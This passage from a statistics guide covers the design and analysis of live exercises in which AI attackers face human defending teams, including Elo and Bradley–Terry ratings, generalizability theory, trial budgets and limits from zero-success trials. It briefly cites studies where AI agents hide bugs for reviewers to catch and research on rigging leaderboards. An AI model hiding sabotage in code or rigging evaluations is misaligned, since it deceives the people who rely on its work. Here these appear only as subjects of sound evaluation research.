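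Luettgau and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that priors are explicit, so other researchers can criticise them, and that treating every success rate as equally likely is often unreasonable. They also recommend simulating results from the prior before the analysis to see whether it implies anything absurd. These are good reasons to use priors, but stating a prior openly doesn't make the conclusion depend on it any less. The stronger argument is that the alternatives also involve assumptions. An analyst who accepts a team spread of zero assumes that all teams are equally good, which is more extreme than any prior in the table.

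*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package for small AI evaluations, uses frequentist confidence intervals and p-values rather than Bayesian methods. It nevertheless describes one of its own recommended intervals as evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. For live matches, the methods based on team averages in earlier sections need fewer assumptions and are a useful check on the model. If the results differ, the cause is probably the prior or the model's assumptions.

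HiBayES treats two systems as equivalent if the 95% interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This Bayesian shortcut is especially risky here because an attacker that has played only a few matches will have an interval wide enough to contain almost any other attacker's. Collecting less data would therefore make it easier to claim equivalence, so organisers should set an equivalence margin instead.

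### Typical and average success

The model's output is easy to misread when teams differ in strength, because an attacker's success rate against a typical team differs from its average over all teams. An attacker with log-odds of 1 against a typical team (strength zero) has a 73% success rate against that team. If team strengths have a standard deviation of 1.5, its average success rate over all teams is only 67%.

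The two figures differ because equal changes in log-odds do not produce equal changes in probability. Against a team 1.5 units weaker than typical, the attacker's success rate rises to 92%, a gain of 19 percentage points. Against a team 1.5 units stronger, it falls to 38%, a loss of 35 points. Strong teams therefore lower the average more than weak teams raise it. The effect reverses when the attacker's success rate against a typical team is below 50%. For example, an attacker that beats a typical team 25% of the time averages about 30% if the spread is 1.2.

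Averaging over teams also shrinks one attacker's lead over another. If attacker B has log-odds of 0, it succeeds 50% of the time both against a typical team and on average. The first attacker leads B by 23 points against a typical team but by 17 points on average. *Position* (2025) warns more generally that ability in an item response model is a parameter defined by the model, and that reading it as a success rate leads to mistakes.

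To calculate the average, the analyst draws many team strengths from the estimated bell curve, converts each to a success rate and takes the mean. The result depends on the estimated spread, which is imprecise with only six teams, so its interval should include that uncertainty. A regulator who wants to know how often the attacker would break into a hospital chosen at random needs the average. The typical rate is the rate for the median hospital, so about half of all hospitals would do worse.

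## Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings when each side keeps its role

Chess federations and AI leaderboards rank competitors by ratings, which are single numbers whose differences predict who will win. The model of attacker and team strength in the previous section is already a rating system, although its numbers look different. In live exercises, ratings can place a newcomer after a few matches and combine results from an uneven schedule, but they can also make a handful of matches look more conclusive than they are.

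### The two formulas

The **Bradley–Terry model** gives every competitor a positive strength π. The probability that competitor i beats competitor j is

π_i / (π_i + π_j),

so a competitor with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in three matches out of four. Ernst Zermelo applied this formula to a chess tournament in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026).

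**Elo ratings**, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess, put the same model on a different scale. If R_i and R_j are the two ratings, the probability that i beats j is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

An Elo lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance. The Elo and Bradley–Terry formulas agree if the Elo rating R is 400 × log₁₀ π plus any constant, where π is the Bradley–Terry strength. One unit of natural log-odds therefore equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

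For live matches, let the attacker's strength be e^(a_i) and the strength of team j on scenario k be e^(t_j + s_k − μ). Dividing the first by the second gives the attacker's odds of winning, e^(μ + a_i − t_j − s_k), which is the model from the previous section. An attacker that beats a team 25% of the time is rated 191 Elo points below that team.

As in the previous section, the data can't determine a shift common to every attacker and team. They can determine the gap between the two groups, because adding 100 points to the attackers alone would raise all their predicted success rates. Sports statisticians use the same structure for home advantage. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) treats a team at home and the same team on the road as two competitors. Home versions meet only road versions, just as attackers meet only defenders.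 With t teams, the model has 2t strengths, one of which is redundant.

### Why each role needs its own rating

Some contests have every AI system play both roles and then give it one rating, which can hide large differences between its results in the two roles. *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 11 coding agents, each a model with a particular scaffold. As Red, an agent adds a feature to a software project and hides a bug in it. As Blue, another agent reviews the code without knowing that it contains a bug. GPT-5.5 came first overall, winning 98.7% of its turns as Blue and 11.3% as Red. Claude Opus 4.8 came second, winning 88.7% as Blue and 27.3% as Red. Ranking the two by their Red results, which matter more to someone worried about sabotage, would reverse their order.

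Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, found a similar split in duels where language models set each other puzzles. A low-effort version of GPT-5.5 solved 89.3% of the valid puzzles it faced, the fifth-highest rate among 18 models. It won only 9.5% of its rounds as puzzle-setter, ranking 12th in that role and 14th overall.

A combined rating also depends on how the organiser adds up results from the two roles. In the SWE-Duel tournament, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than Kimi-K2.7-Code as both Red and Blue, but Kimi has the higher rating because it lost one fewer match. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the order may not matter much, but attack-and-defence contests that award points for several things have the same problem. Under the rules in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), capturing a user flag earns 100 points and keeping a service working earns 13 points a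 round, so a team earns more by keeping a service working for eight rounds than by capturing a user flag.

If attackers only attack and defenders only defend, each side has its own set of ratings, and readers may misinterpret the gaps within a set. In chess, a 191-point lead means that the higher-rated player should win 75% of games against the other. Attackers A and B never play each other, so a 191-point lead for A means that its odds of beating any given team are three times B's. If B beats a team 10% of the time, A should beat that team 25% of the time, and if B beats it 25% of the time, A should beat it 50% of the time. Attackers can be compared only through their results against defending teams, and teams only through their results against attackers.

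### Fitting all matches together or updating after each one

A Bradley–Terry fit takes all the results at once and finds the strengths that make them most probable. Elo's original method updates ratings after each match:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted probability),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as taking a small step towards the best fit after every game. A large K follows real changes quickly but also follows luck.

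The final Elo rating depends on K and on the order of the matches. Suppose an attacker wins 9 of 12 matches against one team. Both start at 1500, and for simplicity the team's rating stays fixed.

| Method | Attacker's lead after nine wins, then three losses | Attacker's lead after three losses, then nine wins |
|---|---|---|
| Elo updates, K = 32 | 59 | 90 |
| Elo updates, K = 64 | 69 | 167 |
| All matches at once | 191 | 191 |

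The updated ratings differ by less than 191 points because twelve matches are too few to move them far from the starting value of 1500, which is set without any information about the attacker. The order of the matches affects the ratings because the latest results count most.

Giving more weight to recent results is useful when players improve or decline. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chess site Lichess uses Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo, for human players, whose skill changes. The paper ranks language models on the Kaggle Game Arena by refitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the matches, because a fixed version of a language model does not change. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, began with Elo updates and later switched to Bradley–Terry.

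Live matches fall between these cases, since the AI attacker stays the same while the defending team learns. Match-by-match updating is still a poor choice because, with six matches per team, it can't distinguish learning from luck. An organiser who expects teams to improve can fit one model to all the matches, with a term for how many a team has already played. With years of results, the organiser could also give older matches less weight. *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship* (2026), a study of professional teams in the video game League of Legends, halves a game's weight every 240 days.

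### How uncertain a rating is

The standard error of an attacker's log-odds against one team is approximately √(1/wins + 1/losses). For 9 wins and 3 losses it is √(1/9 + 1/3) = 0.67, or 116 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 227 points, on either side of the attacker's 191-point lead. It runs from 36 points behind the team to 418 ahead, which corresponds to success rates from 45% to 92%. A rating of "1691" is therefore far more precise than the matches support. Narrowing the interval to 50 points either way would take about 250 matches at the same success rate.

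Ratings stay uncertain even in large tournaments. Each model in Henniger and Poesia's study played 102 duels, and the top model's rating of 1746 had a 95% interval from 1628 to 1959. In a smaller tournament, Minn and colleagues had each of three models play against itself with different scaffolds. The best scaffold's rating was 127 points above average, with an interval from 43 below average to 966 above it. The upper limit is probably so high because the researchers estimated it by resampling the matches, and in some resamples the scaffold hardly ever loses.

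The interval also depends on which competitor fixes the scale. Henniger and Poesia set Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1000, so its interval has no width, and the uncertainty about its ability is included in the other competitors' intervals instead. Checking whether two attackers' intervals overlap can therefore mislead. Plomecka and colleagues instead calculate the variance of the difference between the two ratings. As in a paired design, this leaves out any error the ratings share, such as an error in the strength of a team that both attackers met.

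All these formulas treat matches as independent. Repeated matches against the same team therefore make the intervals too narrow for claims about teams in general, as they do for success rates.

### When a rating has no finite value

As the previous section explained, an attacker that wins every match has an infinite rating. Ratings can also be infinite when every competitor has both won and lost. According to Butler and Whelan, Lester Ford proved in 1957 that all the ratings are finite only if, however the competitors are split into two groups, each group has won at least one match against the other.

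Suppose attacker A and team 1 play two matches and win one each, and attacker B and team 2 do the same. The organiser then adds a single linking match, in which A beats team 2. Because this is the only match between the two pairs, the best-fitting model makes A and team 1 infinitely stronger than B and team 2. It therefore gives B no chance of beating team 1, although the two have never met. Without the linking match, the data would fit any chance from 0% to 100% equally well.

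A linked schedule therefore needs results in both directions, and the organiser can check Ford's condition before fitting a model. If the condition fails, a prior keeps the ratings finite. Butler and Whelan instead suggest reporting each competitor's average predicted success against all possible opponents, counting undetermined matches as 50%. In the example, A would average 75% over the two teams and B 25%. Both figures are finite but rest on five matches.

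### Draws and partial successes

A match can end in a draw only if the judge recognises partial success, such as breaking into the outer machines but not the protected ones. Most AI leaderboards count a draw as half a win and half a loss. Butler and Whelan say this can work well for estimating strengths but not probabilities.

The half-point convention can give very different attackers the same rating. Suppose one attacker gets halfway in all six of its matches, while another reaches the goal in three and gets nowhere in the other three. Both score 3 out of 6, but only the second has shown that it can complete an intrusion.

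Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives draws their own probability. The chances that i wins, draws or loses are proportional to π_i, ν√(π_iπ_j) and π_j, where ν measures how common draws are. If i is three times as strong as j and ν is 1, the chances are 52%, 30% and 17%. As in the original model, i wins three quarters of the matches that don't end in a draw. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026) cites a version of Elo's updates by Szczecinski and Djebbi that uses the same formula.

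In Davidson's model, draws are most likely between equally strong opponents. This is plausible when partial intrusions count as draws, since a much stronger attacker would usually complete the intrusion and a much weaker one would make no progress. It is less plausible when a draw means that neither side achieved anything. In the attack-and-defence contest in *Cybersecurity AI*, 12 of the 23 matches were draws, usually because both teams kept their services running and captured no flags. Only 3 of the 11 decisive wins came from captured flags, so ratings based on these results would be a poor measure of hacking ability.

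An organiser with 24 matches has too few to estimate a separate draw rate for each attacker. Two yes-or-no outcomes, "got in" and "reached the goal", are easier to analyse and to explain.

### Matchups that one number can't describe

Ratings leave out interactions between particular attackers and teams, which in the most extreme cases form a cycle. Suppose attacker A uses stolen logins and attacker B exploits unpatched servers. Team 1 patches promptly but ignores its login records, and team 2 does the opposite. A beats team 1, team 1 stops B, B beats team 2, and team 2 stops A. No set of ratings can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all four competitors the same rating and predicts that each side has a 50% chance of winning every match, although each pairing always ends the same way.

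Mismatches of this kind occur in practice. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a study of about 200 chess programs in which the Bradley–Terry model fitted poorly. Minn and colleagues found a possible case when they had one mid-tier agent attempt all the Red tasks. In the tournament, Kimi-K2.7-Code's tasks had beaten 17.9% of the opponents that attempted them, but none of its 13 tasks beat this agent. The researchers suspect that Kimi's earlier wins came against a few weak defenders. Luck could also explain the result, since tasks with a true success rate of 17.9% would fail 13 times in a row about 8% of the time.

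Balduzzi and colleagues proposed two remedies in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). Multidimensional Elo gives each competitor several numbers to represent cycles. The extra numbers are interaction terms, which a few matches per team can't estimate. Nash averaging treats the results table as a game in which one player chooses attackers and the other chooses teams, each trying to do as well as possible. The teams that the second player would choose at equilibrium determine the attackers' scores, so adding copies of the same team doesn't change those scores.

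That property is a drawback when the copies represent something real. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that Nash averaging cannot give more weight to important tasks and may assess agents on only a few of them. If an exercise includes five ordinary hospital departments and one elite bank team that every attacker finds hardest, Nash averaging puts all the weight on the bank. A regulator concerned with hospitals would learn nothing about them from the scores.

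Ordinary ratings have the opposite weakness, because the choice of opponents can change the ranking. In the example with stolen logins, adding three more teams like team 1 would put A ahead of B. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) shows that people who submit models or prompts to a Bradley–Terry leaderboard can raise a chosen model's rank considerably. Organisers of live matches control who takes part, so they should choose the teams before they know how the attackers work, and never let an attacker's developer choose them. They can also give each type of defender equal total weight, as Plomecka and colleagues do for the ten games in their ranking.

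### Ratings from separate exercises

An attacker that wins half its matches against hospital night staff could receive the same rating, 1500, as one that wins half against a bank's specialists, because 1500 is only a conventional starting point. According to *DataTrace* (2026), which rates AI agents against generated tasks, ratings are directly comparable only if the tasks, tools, prompt, budget and prior are the same. Defenders' scores depend on their opponents too. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a simulated cyber-defence test, one defender averaged −187 points against the standard attacker and −1,116 against a more destructive one.

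Finishing positions are no easier to compare, as Claude's two placings in the 2025 student competitions showed. In 2026, Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 agents, which finished seventh of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). We can't tell from this third result whether the AI improved either, because the field was different again. The 2026 ranking is also uncertain because two human attackers, working with their own AI agents, took on the AI team while the other attackers faced the students. If those two were unusually strong or weak, the AI's position reflects that as well as its skill.

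Shared opponents can make ratings from separate exercises comparable. The League of Legends study compares teams from separate regional leagues through the international events where they meet. An AI attacker works well as a shared opponent because an organiser can rerun the same model and scaffold a year later, if the developer still offers the model. Human teams work less well because their staff learn and leave. Plomecka and colleagues treat a changed scaffold as a new competitor and hold the average rating of unchanged models fixed when new models join.

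The link also needs enough matches. If one attacker wins 3 of 6 matches in each of two exercises, the estimated difference between the two groups of teams is zero, give or take about 390 points, and this error enters every comparison between the exercises. *The Cyber Autonomy Arena* (Singer, Adiga and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standing leaderboard for autonomous attackers and defenders that could run them on many networks. It could provide plenty of linking matches between programs, but it would not show how human teams compare.

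### Whether win counts are enough

If every attacker meets every team equally often, the ratings rank the attackers in the same order as their win counts, so the order adds no information. This is because the best-fitting ratings make each attacker's expected number of wins equal its actual number, and when attackers face the same opponents, more expected wins require a higher rating. The ratings do give predictions for particular pairings and put attackers and teams on a shared scale, but both depend on the assumption that one number is enough to describe each competitor, which 24 matches can hardly test.

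Ratings are more useful when the schedule is uneven. In another version of the invented 24-match exercise, attacker A wins 3 of 6 matches against a strong team, and attacker B wins 4 of 6 against a weak one. A third attacker, C, plays six matches against each team, winning 2 against the strong team and 4 against the weak one. A did better than C against the strong team, and B did as well as C against the weak one, so A's rating is 120 points higher than B's even though B won more matches.

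The margin of error on that lead is about 580 points, because it combines the errors from all four pairings. The ratings correct the bias in the win counts but leave A and B practically tied. An organiser who can arrange a complete schedule should do so and publish a table of each attacker's wins against each team. Organisers of later exercises that share an opponent can then use that table to calculate ratings.

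## How to divide trials among teams, scenarios and reruns

The best way to divide matches depends on how much of the variation in results comes from teams, from networks and from chance. An organiser with 24 matches could run them all with one team on one network, use 24 different teams, or choose something in between. Matches against the same team give partly overlapping information, as the design effect shows, and so do matches on the same network.

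### Measuring the sources of variation first

**Generalizability theory**, a method from educational testing, handles this problem in two stages. A generalizability study, or **G study**, estimates how much variance each source contributes to a single result. A decision study, or **D study**, uses those estimates to predict how precise an average would be under designs that nobody has run yet. According to Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992), Lee Cronbach and colleagues published the first comprehensive treatment of the theory in a 1972 book.

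Brennan explains the method with an invented writing test in which several raters mark each person's essays on several topics. The variance in average difficulty between topics is 0.06, and the variance in strictness between raters is 0.02. People's ranking also changes more from topic to topic than from rater to rater. The test designer should therefore add topics before adding raters. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* supports the same choice with estimates from a real assessment. Ten tasks with one rater each gave an error variance of 0.08 from 10 scores per person, while five tasks with three raters each gave 0.13 from 15 scores.

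For a live exercise, teams and scenarios take the place of topics and raters. If every team defends every scenario equally often, the error variance of one attacker's average success rate is

V_team/T + V_scenario/S + V_interaction/(T × S) + V_residual/(T × S × R),

where T is the number of teams, S the number of scenarios and R the number of runs for each combination of team and scenario. V_team measures how much the attacker's success rate varies from team to team, and V_scenario how much it varies from network to network. V_interaction reflects teams that are unusually good or bad on particular networks. V_residual is what remains, mainly luck. The formula divides each component by the number of separate draws the exercise makes from that source, so R appears only in the last term, and reruns reduce nothing else.

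### Five ways to spend 24 matches

For the invented 24-match exercise, suppose the variance components are 0.05 for teams, 0.03 for scenarios, 0.02 for their interaction and 0.15 for the residual. They sum to 0.25, the variance of a single yes-or-no result at a 50% success rate. The table shows how much each source adds to the error variance under five plans.

| Teams × scenarios × runs | Teams | Scenarios | Interaction | Residual | Standard error (percentage points) |
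|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 24 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 33 |
| 2 × 2 × 6 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 23 |
| 6 × 2 × 2 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 18 |
| 12 × 2 × 1 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 16 |
| 6 × 4 × 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 15 |

The residual adds the same amount in every row because every plan has 24 matches. With one team and one network, it is such a small part of the total that unlimited reruns would lower the standard error only from 33 points to 32. Using two teams and two networks lowers the standard error to 23 with the same 24 matches.

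Going from two teams to six brings a further improvement, but doubling the number to twelve gains less than two points. With twelve teams, the two networks account for more than half of the error, and adding teams can't reduce that part. The plan with six teams and four networks does slightly better than the one with twelve teams and two networks. It needs half as many teams but twice as many networks, so the choice may depend on whether teams or networks are easier to obtain. AISI's five months of work on Zero Energy suggest that good networks can be harder to obtain.

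If 12 teams each defend only two of four networks, with every network used six times, the standard error falls to 14 points. Brennan's writing test shows a similar gain when each topic has its own raters. If 24 teams each defended a different network, the 24 matches would be independent and the standard error would be 10 points, the lowest possible with these components, but few organisers could afford to build 24 networks.

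The standard error also depends on whether the organiser treats the networks as random or fixed. With one network and 24 teams, the standard error is 20 points for a claim about networks in general and 10 points for a claim about that network alone.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to 22 benchmarks for AI agents. It measured reliability, from 0 to 1, as the share of score variation that reflects lasting differences between models. On nine of the benchmarks, even unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10. Each of those nine used only two or three scaffolds, and models' advantages depended on the scaffold, so more tasks would mostly repeat the same scaffold-specific results. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44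 to 0.75.

These projections come from a fitted model and assume that an extra benchmark costs nothing to set up. This is not true of live matches, where each new team or network has its own cost.

### Rates and comparisons

The table applies to an attacker's success rate. In generalizability theory, the difference between an observed rate and the true one is **absolute error**. **Relative error** is the error in comparisons between attackers, so anything that affects all of them equally cancels out, as in a paired design.

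To calculate relative error, the analyst must split each component into a part that both attackers share and a part specific to each attacker. An exercise with one attacker can't provide this split, because it doesn't show whether a team that stopped that attacker would have stopped others too. Suppose the invented components split as follows.

| Source | Total | Shared, so it drops out | Specific to each attacker, so it stays |
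|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Scenario | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Team-by-scenario interaction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Residual | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

If each attacker plays the same six teams on both networks, for 12 matches in all, the relative error variance is 0.01/6 + 0.01/2 + 0.01/12 + 0.15/12 = 0.02 per attacker. The difference between two attackers has twice that variance, so its standard error is √0.04, or 20 points. If A and B each had their own six teams and two networks, the effects of team and network would not cancel, and the standard error would be 27 points.

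In this plan, each team defends each network twice, so it can learn from the first match. The counterbalanced plan from the section on paired designs avoids this and also has a standard error of 20 points. It uses 12 teams, each of which meets A on one network and B on the other. The shared interaction doesn't cancel, because a team meets the two attackers on different networks, but having twice as many teams makes up for this.

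The residual accounts for more than 60% of the relative error, so how matches are divided among teams, networks and reruns matters less for comparing attackers than for estimating one attacker's rate. With two teams, two networks and three runs per attacker on each combination, the standard error of the difference would be 22 points, only slightly larger than with six teams. The organiser would have to assume that teams do not learn from reruns and that the attacker-specific parts of the variance are small.

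Those parts can be large even when average effects are small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. But on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a scaffold that splits questions among several copies of a model lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Opposite effects like these largely cancel in an average, but they can change which model ranks higher.

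Organisers also need to decide whether "the attacker" means a model or a model combined with a particular scaffold. Across nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of model-scaffold combinations had a reliability of at least 0.935, while rankings of models alone had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841. If a model does especially well with one scaffold, that is a real difference between combinations but a source of error when comparing models. An organiser who enters each model with one scaffold can therefore compare those combinations, but needs several scaffolds per model to compare the models. They also found that absolute scores were much less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, so a reliable ranking of attackers does not imply a reliable estimate of any attacker's success rate.

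### When a new team costs more than a run

So far we have assumed that every match costs the same, which favours using as many teams as possible. Recruiting a team, preparing its staff and agreeing on the rules also cost money, but these costs arise only once per team. Medical researchers face the same choice about how many matches to give each team when they decide how many patients to recruit from each hospital.

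Let c be the cost of adding a team, s the cost of one run and ρ the correlation between runs against the same team. With m runs, a team costs c + ms. The variance it contributes is proportional to ρ + (1 − ρ)/m, the design effect divided by m. For a fixed budget, the best m is the one that minimises the product of the two:

(c + ms) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) = cρ + s(1 − ρ) + msρ + c(1 − ρ)/m.

Only the last two terms depend on m. One rises with m and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

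m = √[(c/s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

*Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* gives the same formula, and Zhou and colleagues use an equivalent one for programming problems. If a new team costs ten times as much as a run and the correlation is 0.2, the best number of runs per team is √(10 × 4) ≈ 6.3, or about six.

The number of runs per team does not have to be exact. With these figures, four or ten runs would give about 5% more variance than six for the same money, and two runs about 35% more. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives a medical example in which each patient costs 60 units and each measurement 10. The study was cheapest with four measurements per patient, and cost 3% more with three and 45% more with one.

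The formula assumes the standard error is known, but with few teams it is not. Suppose a run costs 1 unit, a new team costs 10 units and the budget is 84 units. With a 50% success rate, a correlation of 0.2 and no differences between networks, three plans that use the whole budget compare as follows.

| Plan | Matches | Standard error (points) | Margin of a 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
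| 7 teams × 2 runs | 14 | 14.6 | ±36 |
| 6 teams × 4 runs | 24 | 12.9 | ±33 |
| 4 teams × 11 runs | 44 | 13.1 | ±42 |

Plans with four and six teams have nearly the same standard error, but the interval for four teams is much wider because its Student's t multiplier is larger. Even seven teams with 14 matches give a narrower interval than four teams with 44. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) similarly recommends setting a minimum number of groups based on what the intended analysis needs, even when fewer would look more efficient.

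A cost ratio of ten is also probably too high for many live exercises. At the prices used earlier for a 15.4-hour match, five defenders and the AI attacker cost about $4,800, which the organiser pays again for every rerun. Recruiting and preparing a team would have to cost about $48,000 for the ratio to reach ten. If that costs about as much as one match, the best number of runs is two. High ratios are more plausible when defenders' wages don't come out of the organiser's budget, or when permission to test an organisation is the scarce resource.

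When attackers A and B face separate teams, they need not get the same number. Copas and Hooper show that, if the overall variances are equal, each attacker's number of teams should be proportional to the square root of the correlation between its runs against the same team. If that correlation is 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, A should get about eight of 12 teams. The organiser needs to know the correlations beforehand to use this result.

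### When nobody knows the components

Every calculation in this section depends on estimated variance components, and live exercises rarely have enough teams or networks to estimate them well. If results for different teams are normally distributed, a variance estimated from six team averages has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate. With two networks, the interval for the variance between them is from 0.2 to about 1,000 times the estimate. A design that looks best under one set of estimates may therefore be a poor choice.

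More matches don't help unless they come from more teams or networks. Gringras collected 60,112 scored answers, but from only six models and four benchmarks. The estimated reliability of a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Other generalizability studies also use few conditions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared two human raters with seven AI raters on two tasks of each type.

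A small pilot can also give a poor estimate of the correlation between runs by the same team. Suppose an organiser spends six matches on a pilot with three teams and two runs each, and the true correlation is 0.2. The estimated team variance would be zero or negative in about 42% of such pilots (assuming normally distributed data). An organiser who believed that estimate would put all the remaining matches into one team, the worst plan in the table. Zhou and colleagues had better results with two- and three-run pilots on half of their programming problems. The pilots estimated the correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1, but they covered about 50 problems, many more than the number of teams in a live exercise.

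A small pilot can still supply useful information:

- **Costs.** The pilot shows how long a match lasts and how much work it takes to prepare a team, which determine the cost ratio.
- **The approximate success rate.** At 50%, the components add up to 0.25, but at 10% they add up to only 0.09, so components from an exercise with a very different success rate will mislead.
- **Whether reruns differ at all.** In an example from *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator plans five runs on each of 880 coding tasks. If all five runs of a task always agree, one would be enough, but the evaluator cannot discover this from one run per task.

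The pilot should cross teams with networks, even if the main exercise won't. Brennan points out that estimates from a crossed study can predict the precision of a nested design, in which each team has its own networks, but estimates from a nested study can't predict the precision of a crossed design, because a nested study can't separate team variance from scenario variance.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a method that runs every task a few times as a pilot, estimates how unpredictable each one is, and spends most of the remaining budget on the least predictable ones. Across 107 combinations of benchmark and model, this reduced the variance of the average score by 12.8% to 33.6%, depending on the budget, compared with running every task equally often. The method reduces only the noise between runs on a fixed set of tasks. In the plan with six teams and four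 networks, the residual is only about a quarter of the error variance, so uneven reruns could make estimates for those particular teams more precise but would do little for estimates for teams in general.

A safer approach is to choose a design that works reasonably well across a range of variance components. The most cost-efficient design for yes-or-no outcomes can be highly sensitive to correlations that nobody knows in advance (Wu, Wong and Crespi, 2017, *Maximin Optimal Designs for Cluster Randomized Trials*). A **maximin design** is the one whose worst performance over the plausible range is best. Suppose adding a team costs as much as ten runs, and the correlation between runs by the same team could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5. The best number of runs per team is 14 at the low end and three at the high end. Seven runs per team gives at most 12% more variance than the best design for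 the same money, whereas 14 runs could give 48% more and three runs 69% more.

The same reasoning applies to the choice between teams and networks. The organiser can repeat the D study with variance components that make teams matter more, then with ones that make networks matter more.

| Assumed components (team, scenario, interaction, residual) | 12 teams × 2 scenarios | 6 teams × 4 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
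| 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.15 | 16 points | 15 points |
| 0.10, 0.01, 0.02, 0.12 | 14 points | 16 points |
| 0.02, 0.06, 0.02, 0.15 | 20 points | 16 points |

Using 12 teams on two networks is only two points better than using six teams on four networks if teams are the main source of variation, and four points worse if networks are. An organiser who doesn't know which varies more should use six teams and four networks if they can afford the two extra networks.

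## How many matches a claim needs

One verified success is enough to show that an attacker can break in, but showing that it is as good as a human hacker can take hundreds of matches. The numbers in this section are for independent matches, each against a new team, unless the text gives a correlation between matches against the same team. They are also for designs in which the organiser sets the number of matches in advance, although designs with early stopping can need fewer matches.

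### Successes that a short trial misses

An attacker with a true success rate of p loses n independent matches in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the rate is 10%, the attacker loses all 24 matches 8% of the time, so the chance of at least one success is 92%. That chance falls to 65% with ten matches and 41% with five.

The number of attempts affects which model appears to be the first to complete a task. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview is the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 and three other earlier models had only five runs each at the full budget of 100 million tokens. If one of them had a true success rate of 10%, it would probably have failed all five.

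### How many failures rule out a success rate

After n straight failures, the highest plausible success rate is the one at which n failures would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 24 failures this upper limit is 11.7%. The quick approximation 3/n gives 12.5%. The table shows how many matches an organiser needs to rule out a given rate with either no successes or one.

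| Success rate to rule out | Matches needed with no successes | Matches needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The last column applies only if the organiser planned the larger number from the start. Adding matches because an attacker unexpectedly succeeded changes the error rate.

Companies that sell defences make such claims. PacketViper's press release *Full Stack AMTD Contains Autonomous AI-Augmented Red Team Agents* (2026) reports that the company's product neutralised all four runs of AI-driven attack tools against a test network with power, water, fuel and air-conditioning segments. With four matches, the upper limit on the attackers' success rate is 53%, so the true rate could be one in two. A product that failed 30% of the time would still stop four attacks in a row in 24% of such tests.

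The release gives no results for the same attacks without the product, so the tools might have failed anyway. It reports zero false alarms on legitimate traffic. The same formula could give an upper limit for the false-alarm rate, but PacketViper doesn't say how much legitimate traffic it tested.

A small sample can support a more cautious conclusion. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran two AI hacking tools three times each on a training network of 46 machines. Neither tool ever moved from one machine to another, and the paper concluded that such tools could not reliably create attack paths for an exercise. Three failures per tool leave success rates of up to 63% plausible, so "not reliably" is about as much as the runs support. Infrastructure problems also ended every run after 2 to 5.5 hours, and some tools might have got further with more time.

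When teams play several matches each, failures are weaker evidence that attackers have a low success rate. Suppose attackers' success rates vary between teams according to a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1), with a correlation of 0.2 between matches against the same team. The table shows the highest average success rate that remains plausible after 24 failures.

| Teams × matches per team | Upper limit on the average success rate |
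|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 12% |
| 12 × 2 | 13% |
| 6 × 4 | 15% |
| 4 × 6 | 18% |
| 1 × 24 | 33% |

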